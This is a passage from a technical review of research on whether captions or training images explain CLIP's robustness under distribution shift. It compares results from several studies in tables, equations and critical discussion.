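| Supervision | Share of the images | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
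|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 60% | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Labels | 20% | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Captions | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels | 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

In the first two rows, both models classify about 23% of ImageNet correctly. The caption model is slightly worse on ImageNetV2, renditions and sketches, but 2.2 points better on ObjectNet. The full caption model also beats the 40% label model on ObjectNet despite lower ImageNet accuracy, but it is behind the 30% label model on sketches. Fang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model follow roughly the same trend and that captions add no robustness. The ObjectNet results may reflect a small benefit from captions for unusual viewpoints and backgrounds,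 but no difference in the table is close to the original CLIP's 35-point lead on sketches.

Half a million captions may be too few to train a good text encoder. Fang and colleagues therefore took the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs, froze it, and trained a new image encoder to match it. The resulting model reached 38.3% on ImageNet and 15.5% on ImageNet-R. Interpolating between the label models gives about 15.3% on ImageNet-R at the same ImageNet accuracy, so the better text encoder made the model more accurate but no more robust.

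The captions also lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template such as "A photo of a" plus the class name, contrastive training reached 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than label training. The contrastive loss therefore does not explain the caption models' low accuracy.

### Flickr pictures without a text encoder

ImageNet-Captions contains only ImageNet pictures, so training on it cannot show what a more varied collection does. For that, Fang and colleagues used the captioned Flickr pictures of YFCC-15M, on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. They asked whether a model could gain as much from these pictures without a text encoder, and trained one in two stages:

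1. They took a vision transformer that other researchers had trained with SimCLR on all the pictures in YFCC-15M, without any text.
2. They searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names. If a picture's text named exactly one class, it received that class as its label, and otherwise they dropped the picture. This left 1.7 million pictures, or 11.4% of the collection, on which they fine-tuned the model as an ordinary classifier.

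| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, on all pictures and captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Both models keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift and lie above the trend for models trained on ImageNet. Most of the second model's ability seems to come from the SimCLR stage. Without it, models trained on labels from class-name matches reached at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Training for more than one pass through the labelled pictures lowered accuracy, probably because many of the labels were wrong.

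### Prompts and contrastive losses

The text prompts probably don't cause CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred tests on a trained CLIP model, varying the wording, the class names, and the number of prompts they averaged over. In some tests they surrounded the class name with random words. The choice of prompt could change accuracy a lot. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate, and mixing random guesses into the model's predictions had the same effect.

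To test whether the contrastive loss explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues evaluated several self-supervised models trained on ImageNet images, including a later version of SimCLR. These models had little or no effective robustness. A masked autoencoder, which has no contrastive loss, had somewhat more, but still much less than CLIP, and they could not explain why.

They ran no new experiment on the number of training images, relying instead on the finding by Taori, Miller and their colleagues that training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

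### How far "data, not language" holds

Fang and colleagues conclude by elimination that the choice of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They think language still contributes indirectly, because web images already come with text, so developers can train on a very varied collection without paying people to label it.

The YFCC experiment shows that a model can do nearly as well without a text encoder or full sentences. It doesn't show what would happen with no text at all, because the labels came from the captions. The model still relied on people's words to learn which pictures showed a dog. Human labels for the same Flickr pictures would have made a cleaner test, but no such labels existed for the whole collection.

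The ImageNet-Captions experiment compares captions with human labels, but its models have low accuracy. A model that gets 2.7% of sketches right has learned little about sketches, and a difference of a point or two between such models is weak evidence about models that score 76% on ImageNet. ImageNet also contains few drawings for captions to describe. Captions might not help a model trained only on photographs, yet still help a model trained on both photographs and drawings of dogs to connect the two. Only the YFCC experiment could have shown such an effect, and it compares just two models.

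Neither collection is the one OpenAI used to train CLIP. The large CLIP model keeps 97% of its ImageNet accuracy under shift, compared with 53% for CLIP trained on YFCC. Some of that difference reflects the large model's much higher accuracy, but some may have other causes that don't appear when training on only 15 million images.

Despite these objections, the experiments show that captions alone do not make a model robust, since training with them on ImageNet's pictures did not. Switching from ImageNet to Flickr pictures also raised effective robustness with either kind of training. The experiments are weaker evidence that captions add nothing when the image collection is large and varied.

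### Six sources of image-text pairs

If the choice of images matters most, CLIP models trained on different collections should differ in robustness. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six public data sources. They used the same CLIP training method and ResNet-50 image encoder for every source, and varied the number of image-text pairs and training passes to get a trend line for each.

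| Source | Pairs | Origin | Particularly robust on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr | – |
| LAION | 15 million | web pages in a public archive | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | 12 million | web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | a stock-photo company | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia | – |

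Models trained on the six sources fall on the same line on ImageNetV2, but on clearly different lines on the other shifts. No source is best on every shift, and Wikipedia's carefully selected pictures do not necessarily do better than sources with hardly any filtering. These results fit the view that CLIP's robustness depends on its training images, because all of the models learned from captions with the same loss and still differ. But the sources differ in their captions as well as their pictures, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

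A model trained on a mixture of sources is less robust than one trained on the better source alone, though the extra data can still make it more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting line lay between the lines for the two sources. It stayed in about the same place when they used all 30 million pairs. Changing the proportions within a fixed total of 15 million moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

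Nguyen and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model with two classes, similar to the one from Miller and colleagues, and prove that mixing dilutes robustness there too. A made-up example in the notation of Miller and colleagues shows how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the direction of the shift, for instance from photographs to drawings. In source A, which contains some drawings, the two classes have their centres at $\pm(\mu + a\Delta)$. In source B, which contains none, the centres are $\pm\mu$. A basic classifier can use the average position of the first class as its weight vector $\theta$. If a share $q$ of the data comes from source A, this average is

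$$\theta = \mu + q\,a\,\Delta$$

Suppose $\mu$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $\Delta$. A classifier's deviation from the baseline trend then depends on

$$\cos(\theta,\Delta) = \frac{q\,a}{\sqrt{1+q^2a^2}}$$

With $a = 0.5$, the cosine is 0.45 for source A alone, 0.24 for an equal mixture and 0 for source B alone. Doubling the data leaves $q$ unchanged. A model trained on the larger mixture estimates the average more precisely and is more accurate, but it stays on the same line.

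Combining trained models gives a similar result. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the class scores of a YFCC model and a LAION model with equal weights, the combination fell on the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two sources. The same held for six models, one per source. A developer considering a new source can therefore train a model on that source alone, average its scores with the existing model's, and estimate how the source would affect robustness before paying for a full training run.

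Their mathematical model may also explain why filtering helps. LAION's makers had used an existing CLIP model to discard web pictures that didn't match their text, and new CLIP models trained on the rest were more robust to some shifts. From 2023, researchers took up the separate question of which property of a collection produces robustness.

### Labels found in captions

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, surveyed more than 200 released models. They called a model robust if it reached at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Only the large CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC models passed on natural shifts, which seems at first to favour captions. No model passed on synthetic shifts. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the survey, was trained without captions and kept 81% of its ImageNet accuracy.

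All three robust models learned from captions, but they also trained on at least 400 million noisy web pairs, used large image encoders and trained for long enough to become accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* treats all four properties as necessary because no model passed without them. Since every model that passed had all four, a survey like this can't show whether the captions or the images made them robust.

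The same three researchers then trained their own models for *Caption supervision enables robust learners*. They compared the accuracy of CLIP models under natural shift with that of ordinary classifiers whose labels came from class names in the captions, as in the YFCC experiment by Fang and colleagues. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP models when trained on images from LAION and Conceptual Captions, but always less robust when trained on images from YFCC. When tested on ImageNet-A, they did much worse than the CLIP models whatever the source of the training images.

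The YFCC result differs from the near-tie that Fang and colleagues found, probably because these classifiers had no SimCLR stage and so learned only from pictures whose captions named a class. The researchers also trained both kinds of model on such a subset, which removes the difference in pictures:

| Training on about 2 million YFCC pictures | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
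| CLIP, random pictures | 11.9 | 5.4 |
| CLIP, pictures whose caption names a class | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| Labels from captions, the same pictures as in the row above | 15.1 | 8.4 |

Choosing the pictures by their captions doubled CLIP's accuracy under shift, with the training method and the number of pictures nearly unchanged. Captions can therefore help by selecting images, even before a model learns from the words. With the pictures fixed, CLIP training still beat training on labels from captions by 2.4 points under shift, but by only 1.6 points on ImageNet. This is modest evidence that full captions contain useful information that the matched labels lack, though accuracy was again very low.

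To compare the methods at higher accuracy, the researchers built CaptionNet. It covers only 100 ImageNet classes, which makes the task easier, and combines human-labeled images with images whose labels come from captions. The next table shows some of the results. Accuracy under shift is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A for the same classes.

| Training images | Number | Supervision | ImageNet, 100 classes (%) | Average under shift (%) |
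|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 1.2 million | labels | 73.6 | 23.8 |
| YFCC | 14.8 million | captions | 75.1 | 42.7 |
| LAION | 13.7 million | captions | 74.1 | 52.3 |
| ImageNet, OpenImages and LAION pictures of the 100 classes | 713,000 | captions | 53.0 | 29.6 |
| The same 713,000 pictures | 713,000 | labels | 83.3 | 54.6 |
| OpenAI's CLIP images | 400 million | captions | 90.0 | 70.7 |

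The first three models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The two caption models differ by nearly 10 points under shift, and this difference must come from their data because they share a training method. The 713,000 mixed pictures give the clearest comparison between captions and labels. Labels lead by 25 points under shift, though much of that lead reflects higher overall accuracy. Still, the label model slightly outperforms the LAION caption model under shift with about one-twentieth as many pictures, so a model can reach this level of robustness without a text encoder if it has varied pictures and mostly clean labels.

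Training on captions worked better than training on labels when the labels were poor or most pictures showed classes other than those being tested. Label training failed completely when all the labels came from captions, whereas CLIP training on the same 454,000 LAION pictures reached 40.2% on ImageNet. Adding 2.2 million YFCC pictures from all 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 100-class ImageNet set raised the CLIP model's accuracy under shift from 21.7% to 27.2%, but lowered the label model's from 33.3% to 18.1%. This gives caption training a considerable advantage on web data, because most web pictures show none of the classes being tested.

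The words around the class names also helped. Deleting every word that was not part of a class name or prompt lowered the CLIP model's accuracy from 57.4% to 47.6% on ImageNet, and from 21.7% to 17.7% under shift. The model kept 37% of its ImageNet accuracy under shift, compared with 38% before the deletion, so the extra words seem to improve accuracy in general rather than robustness. Fang and colleagues had found that templates worked better than full captions, but a template always names the right class, while a Flickr caption with most of its words deleted may not name any class.

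### When captions help on new tasks

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) studied how well models transfer to new tasks, which is another form of generalisation. They froze each image encoder and trained linear probes on tasks such as telling apart aircraft, flowers or breeds of pet. The probes learn from labelled examples of the new task, so the results do not measure whether a dog classifier still works on drawings of dogs.

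Santurkar and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR, whose contrastive loss is nearly the same but uses distorted copies of a picture instead of captions. They gave both the same ResNet-50, the same pictures and the same image distortions. When they used CLIP's usual simple cropping instead, CLIP's transfer accuracy fell by 10% and SimCLR's by 50%, so without this control one could easily mistake an effect of cropping for an effect of captions.

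The experiments began with COCO, a set of about 120,000 pictures with five captions each. The captions were written by paid annotators who had been told to describe the important parts of each picture.

| Trained on COCO | COCO (%) | Average on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 90.6 | 47.2 |
| SimCLR | 89.0 | 56.0 |
| CLIP, one fixed caption per picture | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, a random one of five captions each time | 89.8 | 61.3 |

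Training with captions gave a small advantage on new tasks, and a larger one when the model was trained on several captions for the same picture. But when trained on 100,000 pictures from Conceptual Captions or YFCC, CLIP did worse than SimCLR. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the difference to three properties of the data.

The first is size. Captions lowered transfer accuracy on datasets smaller than about 50,000 pictures from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions or 500,000 from YFCC. Above these sizes CLIP transferred better than SimCLR, and more pictures did not close the gap because SimCLR's accuracy had almost stopped rising. The researchers suggest that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. But they trained on at most 2 million pictures, and later self-supervised models trained on billions of web images are a much harder test of that claim.

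Captions also need to describe what is in the picture. People on Flickr rarely write what anyone can already see, and often add a story or a place instead. Santurkar and colleagues used BLIP, a model that scores and writes captions, to estimate how well captions described their pictures. One pair from COCO helped transfer about as much as two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. To check that the captions were responsible, they kept 100,000 pictures from each web source and replaced the captions with ones written by BLIP. CLIP trained on these pairs did as well as CLIP trained on COCO. This is the most direct evidence that the text itself can matter, since the pictures stayed the same. But BLIP had learned from other image-text pairs, so its captions also brought in knowledge from outside the 100,000 pictures.

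Captions work better if they use consistent wording. Santurkar and colleagues wrote artificial captions for COCO from its object labels. Captions that listed every object and always used the same word for it gave 59.2% on new tasks. Leaving out some objects lowered this to 57.7%, and varying the words as well lowered it to 56.6%. Showing the model several different captions per picture raised the score to 58.9%.

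*Caption supervision enables robust learners* also tested whether better captions improve robustness. Adding BLIP's captions made no difference on the 100-class ImageNet set, but combining human and BLIP captions improved results by 10% on OpenImages, whose original captions were poor. The two groups of researchers seem to reach opposite conclusions about YFCC. Its captions needed the most data to beat SimCLR, yet they always beat labels found in the captions. Both findings can be true because a vague caption harms a label derived from it at least as much as it harms CLIP, but doesn't affect SimCLR.

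### CLIP and DINO on the same ten million pictures

In 2025, Liu and colleagues extended the comparison by training matched CLIP and DINO models on 10 million web pictures from DataComp, a public image-text collection. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on each encoder.

| Test set | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) | CLIP's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 | −0.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 | −0.5 |
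| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 | −3.2 |
| Stanford Cars, models of car | 74.7 | 54.1 | 20.6 |
| CUB, species of bird | 52.3 | 43.0 | 9.3 |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 80.7 | −2.0 |

CLIP has no advantage under distribution shift in these results. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data determines robustness, while captions help with fine distinctions. The claim about captions holds for cars and birds but not for flowers. Web captions often give the make of a car, which may be why the lead on cars is so large.

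Both robustness tests are very mild, and neither changes the style of the pictures. Liu and colleagues did not test sketches or renditions, where OpenAI's original CLIP had a much larger lead than on ImageNetV2. The linear probes were also trained on ImageNet's labels, which removes much of CLIP's effective robustness. By Andreassen and colleagues' baseline for ImageNetV2, models with these ImageNet accuracies should score 52.8% and 53.5%, so neither is noticeably above the trend. Even the original CLIP, which Liu and colleagues tested the same way, is less than a point above it, so this test can't reveal much about the source of CLIP's robustness.

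In another analysis, Liu and colleagues compared CLIP and DINO by looking for pairs of pictures that one model places close together and the other far apart. CLIP tended to group pictures by the kind of object or by the writing in them, even when the style differed, while DINO responded more to colour and style. A drawing and a photograph of the same object might therefore be closer together for CLIP than for DINO, but the researchers did not test whether this makes CLIP more accurate on drawings.

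### Adding language to a label-trained model

Text can also enter training without any captions. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, kept the pictures and labels of ordinary supervised training and added knowledge from a frozen language model. In their first method, the language model encodes one written description per class. For each batch of $N$ pictures, they compute a table $S_v$ of similarities between the image vectors and a table $S_l$ of similarities between the matching descriptions. The loss is

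$$L = L_{\mathrm{cls}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. If the descriptions of two breeds of dog are similar, the loss pushes pictures of the two breeds closer together. The second method has no extra loss and instead passes the image features through a frozen block of the language model before classifying them.

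The models learned from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and took their tests under shift without further training.

| Training | TinyImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 58.7 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| Labels and class descriptions | 65.6 | 15.0 | 2.9 |
| Labels and a frozen language block | 60.0 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

Language improved accuracy on renditions without any change to the training pictures. It also improved accuracy on TinyImageNet, by 6.9 points with the class descriptions, and Gowda and colleagues did not fit a baseline trend to separate added robustness from the effect of higher ordinary accuracy. If accuracy on ImageNet-R followed ordinary accuracy with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, the gain in ordinary accuracy from the class descriptions would have raised ImageNet-R accuracy to about 13.7%. That would leave 1.3 points of added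 robustness, but a somewhat steeper slope would explain the whole gain.

The method helped more with spurious features. In one test, nearly all the blonde people in the training pictures were women, and the model had to recognise gender in pictures where this pattern was reversed. Overall accuracy rose from 61.3% to 72.1% with class descriptions and to 75.9% with the frozen language block. But when Gowda and colleagues assigned the descriptions to the wrong classes, accuracy still reached 68.9%. So about 70% of the gain from the descriptions did not depend on correct text, and may come from the extra constraint on the image vectors.

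## From 2022: How captions could make a model more robust

When researchers held the training images constant, captions added little or no robustness. Several explanations of CLIP's results still involve captions, which could affect either which images a model can learn from or what it learns from each one.

### Pictures that nobody has labelled

The indirect explanation, from Fang and colleagues, is that captions let developers train on varied web pictures without paying for labels. Many of those pictures show none of the classes in the test, so they help only if a model can learn about those classes from pictures of other things. If it can, adding such pictures should help a vision-language model but not a supervised one, which can't use a picture without a label.

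Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, tested this prediction for a different kind of robustness. They call a model robust if, despite unbalanced training data, it does about as well on rare classes as on common ones. They measure this by the rank correlation between a class's number of training pictures and the model's accuracy on that class. The measure doesn't use sketches or other shifted images.

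In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, adding captioned pictures of other ImageNet classes made both CLIP and supervised models more robust in this sense. Adding Flickr pictures from YFCC, many of which show things outside ImageNet's list, helped CLIP but not the supervised models, because those pictures had no labels. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* had found much the same under real distribution shift, where extra Flickr pictures from outside the tested classes helped CLIP and harmed a label-trained model.

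This gives captions an advantage over labels, but not over self-supervised training, which can use any picture with or without text.

### Contrast within a class

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that captions also help directly. They dispute Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the text and the contrastive loss contribute little. They support their argument with proofs about a simplified model, followed by experiments.

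In the simplified model, a picture and its caption both reflect a short list of features, such as what the animal looks like and what it stands on. Both encoders are linear, and so is the contrastive loss. After training, the similarity between a picture with features $u$ and a text with features $v$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) \approx \sum_i \sum_j C_{ij}\,u_i\,v_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the average product, over the training pairs, of feature $i$ in the picture and feature $j$ in its caption.

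Take a made-up collection of cows and camels. The animal feature averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, because animals differ in colour, build and pose. The background feature is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In 95% of the training pictures, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. The prompt "a photo of a cow" has an animal feature of 1 and no background, so the model answers "cow" if

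$$w\,x_{\text{animal}} + 0.9\,x_{\text{background}} > 0$$

The 0.9 is 0.95 − 0.05, the average product of the background in the picture and the animal in the caption. The weight $w$ is 2 if each caption describes the particular animal, because the picture and the caption then have the same animal feature, whose average square is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. If the captions contain only the word "cow" or "camel", the caption's feature is always 1 or −1, and $w$ is 1.

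Now show the model a cow on sand with an animal feature of 0.8. With detailed captions the score is 2 × 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.7, which means "cow". With class names alone it is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which means "camel". Over all cows, the results are:

| Captions describe | Weight on the animal | Cows on grass recognised | Cows on sand recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| the particular animal | 2 | 93% | 71% |
| only its class | 1 | 97% | 54% |

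Adding "on grass" to the captions changes none of these numbers, because it affects only the scores of texts that mention a background, and neither prompt does. Xue and colleagues prove a related result, that describing variation in the spurious feature, such as the shade of the grass, has almost no effect, while describing variation in the animal helps.

The mechanism is called intra-class contrasting. CLIP's loss treats one cow's caption as wrong for another cow, which rewards the model for learning how cows differ. Supervised training gives all cows the same label and favours whatever stays the same from picture to picture, which may be the grass. The proof assumes, among other things, that class and background match almost perfectly in training. Under its assumptions, once backgrounds are random, a supervised classifier gets at most two thirds of all pictures right and at most one third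 of those with misleading backgrounds. CLIP gets at least 81% and about 69%, and no classifier could do better than 85% overall. On pictures like the training data, the supervised classifier is ahead, at 99.4% against 93.9%, so CLIP's lead under shift does not come from generally higher accuracy.

### Features shared between classes

The theory's other mechanism depends on what else is in the picture. Suppose every training picture of the class "tree" shows green leaves, but some pictures of wolves have bare trees in the background. The bare trees don't help a supervised model predict "wolf", so it can keep treating green as part of being a tree. A caption such as "a wolf among bare trees" lets CLIP learn that trees and green leaves are separate things.

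Xue and colleagues model this with $m$ pairs of classes. Each class has a true feature of strength 1 and a spurious one of strength $\alpha$ that always accompanies it in training. Both also appear in pictures of other classes, more weakly (by a factor $\beta < 1$) and independently of each other. If captions mention everything, CLIP classifies all shifted pictures correctly once there are enough pairs:

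$$m > 1 + \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(\alpha^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, a supervised model gets at most 60% right. CLIP gets everything right if there are more than 1,792 pairs, or about 3,600 classes. If the spurious feature is only twice as strong as the true one, about 130 classes are enough. A wide range of subjects therefore helps even if most of them never appear in the test.

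The captions must also mention these background features often enough. Below a threshold frequency, accuracy under shift is at most 50%, and captions that contain only the class label give no robustness. In the example with $\alpha = 10$, captions could leave out each background feature about half the time if there were twice the minimum number of classes.

### Tests of the theory

The cleanest test uses handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits have a blue background and 99.5% of the high ones have a red background, but at test time the colours are random. The "captions" are short lists of numbers, so Xue and colleagues could control exactly how often a caption gave the specific digit rather than just its group, or the specific shade rather than just the colour. With enough detail about the digits, CLIP training did better than label training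 under shift, but with too little it lost much of its robustness. Detail about the shade hardly mattered. These results agree with the theory, but the captions are unlike those people write.

The tests with real captions used COCO and about 300,000 pictures from Conceptual Captions for training, and ImageNet and its shifted versions for testing. Most of these runs trained only small networks on top of OpenAI's frozen CLIP encoders. At equal in-distribution accuracy, training with captions gave higher accuracy under shift than training with labels, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced the advantage. But the caption-trained networks were less accurate in-distribution than the label-trained ones and only about as accurate under shift, so they would have been no better for classifying sketches, for example. The frozen encoders had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs,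 so it is hard to attribute the advantage to the new captions.

In one experiment, Xue and colleagues trained the encoders from scratch and removed from CLIP's loss every comparison between images and texts of the same class. Robustness fell, as the theory of intra-class contrasting predicts. The same change had made no clear difference when they trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, which they attribute to the small networks' limited capacity.

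The theory also covers self-supervised models. SimCLR contrasts pictures of the same class too, so it should learn similar features. But it needs a classifier fitted to labels, and that classifier can pick up the spurious feature again. In the tests on frozen encoders, SimCLR was about as robust as models trained on labels and less robust than zero-shot CLIP. The same reasoning would explain why CLIP lost effective robustness when Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to its image vectors.

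According to this theory, text should not help unless it describes details of individual pictures. But when Gowda and colleagues gave a supervised model one description per class, it helped a little. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 18.2% on pictures of water birds with land behind them, a combination reversed from training. However, their loss differs from CLIP's, and even mismatched descriptions helped in their test with hair colour.

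### Descriptive captions and a changing list of classes

Wen and colleagues used the images from Fang and colleagues' ImageNet-Captions dataset but varied the captions, from templates containing only a class name to titles, descriptions and tags combined. Among the natural captions, more descriptive text raised CLIP's accuracy and made it depend less on how common a class was. The least descriptive captions gave results close to those of the templates.

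CLIP favoured common classes less than a supervised model did, even with templates, which contain no more information than labels. This is because of the loss used in training. Supervised training compares every picture with all 1,000 classes, while CLIP compares it only with the texts in the same batch. A batch of 1,024 pictures from ImageNet-Captions contains about 600 different classes, and a batch of web data covers a much smaller share of all the subjects.

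To test this, Wen and colleagues trained a supervised model with the loss

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{k \in V} e^{s_k}}$$

where $V$ is a random selection of classes that includes the correct one, $y$, and changes during training. With 100 of the 1,000 classes in $V$, a picture of a rare class competes with any given common class only about one time in ten, so the common classes have less chance to crowd it out. The supervised model became about as robust to imbalance as CLIP with templates. Very small selections reduced the bias most, and selections of around 100 classes also improved accuracy. A similar change to DINO improved its transfer to new tasks after training on uncurated web images.

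These results apply to only some kinds of distribution shift. One is a change in how common each class is between training and test, which occurs when CLIP is trained on unbalanced web data and tested on equal numbers of images per class. Drawings are a different problem because they are rare within a class, and choosing which classes to compare doesn't change the ratio of dog drawings to dog photographs. Another result from the same experiments is more relevant. Training on web pictures that varied more within each class also made CLIP more robust to imbalance, even though the amount of data stayed the same.

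### What robust models have inside

Crabbé and colleagues looked for differences between the image vectors of robust and non-robust models, 39 in all. In many robust zero-shot CLIP models, a few entries of the vector are far larger than the rest. They call these outlier features and detect them with the kurtosis, averaged over images:

$$\mathrm{Kurtosis} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

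Here $h$ is an image vector with $d$ entries, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those entries. Entries that follow a normal distribution give 3, while a vector of 99 zeros and one 10 gives about 98.

None of the non-robust models had outlier features, and neither did CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the kurtosis. When Crabbé and colleagues averaged the weights of a zero-shot and a fine-tuned model in different proportions, kurtosis closely followed effective robustness. They suspect that large and varied training data cause both. No experiment has added or removed outlier features to see whether robustness changes, so the absence of these features may be a useful warning sign, but they haven't been shown to explain robustness.

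The same study counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as objects, materials and colours, each model represents. A concept counted if some direction in the model's vectors separated pictures that contain it from those that don't with an average precision of at least 0.9. Zero-shot CLIP models represented more concepts than supervised models, but so did two of the three ImageNet-Captions models, which are not robust. The third, whose text also included tags, represented only slightly more than a supervised ResNet-50. Language seems to help a model represent more concepts without making it more robust, which agrees with what Fang and colleagues found from accuracy alone.

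### Shape and texture

A drawing keeps an object's shape and loses most of its texture, so a model that relies on shape should cope better with drawings. Captions might encourage this, since people use the same word for a photographed dog and a drawn one. The usual test shows pictures in which the two cues conflict, for example the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the standard score:

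$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

A model that classifies 30 such pictures as "cat", 50 as "elephant" and 20 as something else has a shape bias of 30/80, or 37.5%.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered or unusual pictures. Twelve of the sets contain pictures distorted to varying degrees, for example by noise or rotation, and the other five include sketches and silhouettes. The table gives the average accuracy of some of the models over all 17 sets.

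| Model | Training images | Trained with | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million | labels, mostly machine-made | 82.9 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | labels | 73.3 |
| CLIP, smaller vision transformer | 400 million | captions | 70.8 |
| Large vision transformer | about 1 million | labels | 70.6 |
| SimCLR, widest ResNet-50 | about 1 million | images alone | 67.7 |
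| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | labels | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | about 1 million | labels | 50.1 |

CLIP does well here, but models trained without captions match or beat it. In a regression over the 52 models, the size of the training set had by far the clearest effect on accuracy. Supervised models trained with the same image distortions as SimCLR did just as well on noise and low contrast, so SimCLR's good results there came from the distortions.

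Geirhos and colleagues also tried to transfer CLIP's robustness by training a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet with labels from CLIP, but this made it no more robust. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder also did poorly on most of the distortions, so the image-text loss alone was not enough to make a model robust. The loss may still help when combined with a vision transformer, since Geirhos and colleagues found an interaction between the two.

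Shape bias does not require captions. Vision transformers trained on labels and adversarially trained ResNet-50s both had more of it than most convolutional networks. The ResNets' shape bias rose steadily with the strength of adversarial training, but the most strongly trained one had the lowest accuracy of the group, so a higher shape bias doesn't guarantee better results under distortion. The developmental diet work also produced shape-based models without captions, by imitating how human vision develops and using image collections with class labels.

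A model's reliance on texture can also change with longer training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one CLIP model through 65 passes over its data. The model relied heavily on texture early on and less later, while its loss of accuracy under noise also shrank. Texture reliance and accuracy loss had a correlation of 0.62, but many things change together as a model trains, and the captions were the same throughout.

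The test itself may be unreliable. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) proposes a replacement on which a ResNet-50's preference for texture falls from 0.77 to 0.49. It also criticises the old test for showing a larger rise in shape preference after adversarial training than after methods aimed at shape. The mismatch between shape bias and accuracy in adversarially trained models could therefore partly result from how shape bias is scored. Robust CLIP models also still use texture. In two of OpenAI's vision transformers, Crabbé and colleagues found that the direction with the most influence on the answer responded most clearly to meshed, flecked and perforated surfaces.

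### Interventions, correlations and proofs

The proposals differ in how thoroughly experiments have tested them and in how well they fit the finding that captions add little when the images stay the same.

| Proposed mechanism | Main evidence | Fit with that finding |
|---|---|---|
| Captions make unlabelled pictures usable | intervention: adding pictures outside the tested classes | good, since the benefit should vanish when the pictures are equal |
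| Contrast within a class | proof; interventions on artificial captions and on the loss | only if the captions in those experiments lacked detail |
| Features shared between classes | proof; indirect support from replacing captions with labels | only if those captions rarely mentioned other objects |
| Comparing only some classes at a time | intervention on supervised models and DINO, for class imbalance | good, since it needs no text |
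| Outlier features | correlation across 39 models | good, since ImageNet-Captions models lack them |
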